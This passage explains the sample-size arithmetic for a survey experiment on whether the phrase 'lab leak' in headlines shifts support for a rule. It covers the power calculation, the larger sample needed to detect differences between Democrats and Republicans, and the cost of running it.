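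The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that 50% of those who read the plain account support the rule, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people.

The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much yes-or-no answers vary when opinion is evenly split, and the 2 accounts for comparing two groups. Four versions would need about 6,270 people in all. If the researchers compared each of the other three versions with the plain account and tightened the false-alarm limit to allow for three comparisons, they would need about 2,090 people per version.

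Detecting polarization takes far more people. The researchers would have to measure the effect of "lab leak" separately among Democrats and Republicans, then subtract one effect from the other. If the parties are equal in size, each party's effect is estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of the standard deviation). Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The experiment therefore needs four times as many people, or about 6,270 per version and 25,100 in all, not counting independents, to detect a 5-point difference between the parties' effects.

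A sample of 25,100 people is large for a psychology experiment but not especially expensive. Hou and colleagues' participants earned about $26 an hour on average. At that rate, paying each person for six minutes would cost about $66,000, before the recruitment company's fees.

Even so, the experiment could miss a small effect. If "lab leak" in a headline moved support by only 1.6 points, the average for metaphorical words, detecting it would take about 15,300 people per version, even without testing for party differences. Failing to find a 5-point effect would therefore suggest that reading the phrase once has too little effect to be worth much argument, but wouldn't prove that it has none. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up if people encounter the same language repeatedly.

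The researchers also couldn't save money by testing for an average effect first and comparing the parties only if they found one. If "lab leak" raised support by five points among Republicans and lowered it by five among Democrats, the average effect would be zero.
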